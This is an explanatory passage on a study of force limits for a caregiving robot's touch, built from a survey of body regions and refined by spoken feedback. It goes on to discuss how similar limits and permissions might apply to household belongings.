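In one study, 98 people aged 32 to 77, half of whom reported a disability, imagined a soft, human-shaped helper robot. On a diagram that divided the body into 37 regions, they marked where they would be comfortable with the robot's touch. They chose arms and hands most often, and hardly ever the buttocks or genitals.

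Madan and colleagues turned these choices into starting limits on force:

limit = 0.7 × pain limit × (times people chose this region / times people chose the most popular region)

The pain limits came from earlier biomechanical research. As an invented example, suppose the upper arm has a pain limit of 150 newtons and was chosen 60 times, more than any other region, while the abdomen has a limit of 110 newtons and was chosen 15 times. The robot may then press with up to 105 newtons on the arm but only about 19 on the abdomen.

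The researchers made a big assumption when they converted popularity into force in the formula, because participants said only where a robot may touch them, not how hard. Someone who never wants a robot to touch their stomach has not agreed to the 19 newtons the formula allows there. The limits are therefore only a starting point, and the person can change them by speaking. If they say "my stomach hurts a bit", the robot slightly lowers the limit for the abdomen.

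Reducing pressure on the stomach may press the arm harder against the shoulder, so the robot also needs an order of priority. It backs away, tries different orders in a simulation of itself and the person, and resumes with the one it has learned. These pauses averaged 52 seconds at first and later fell to about 30.

In simulated bed baths, the system exceeded people's limits significantly less often than one with fixed priorities or one that reacted to the worst violation. Eight people without visible mobility limitations then tried it on a real robot arm, which wiped ground coffee off their limbs. Seven preferred it to the system that reacted to the worst violation. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. Average ratings barely differed for comfort (4.82 against 4.65 out of 5) and safety (4.65 against 4.59). The preference may have had more to do with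 how well the robot cleaned (3.06 against 2.53).

In a separate test, 10 of 11 people preferred describing their discomfort in words to giving a force in newtons. A household robot should probably likewise accept "be more careful with that" rather than ask for a limit in centimetres.

### From bodies to belongings

To do the same for belongings, researchers would first need a replacement for the body map, because homes contain different objects, whereas everyone has roughly the same 37 body regions. A survey would have to ask about kinds of objects and then vary the factors that make people treat two similar objects differently. Hu and colleagues list ownership, emotional value and handling norms among the things a robot needs to learn about people's belongings.

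The answers would also have to cover more than force. For a vase, the force that breaks it could replace the pain limit, but a force limit wouldn't stop a robot from gently opening a housemate's letter. Each object would need separate permissions for touching, moving, opening and throwing away. Severity ratings, like those for the smashed vase, wouldn't supply these permissions because they don't measure what is permitted.

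Feedback is the harder problem. In PrioriTouch, the person who feels the pressure is present and can usually complain before the robot injures them. A housemate may come home hours after the robot has moved the box, and a broken vase may be the first sign that the robot's limit for it was too high. The starting limits for irreplaceable things would therefore have to be much stricter than the average answer suggests, and the robot would have to ask the owner before relaxing them.
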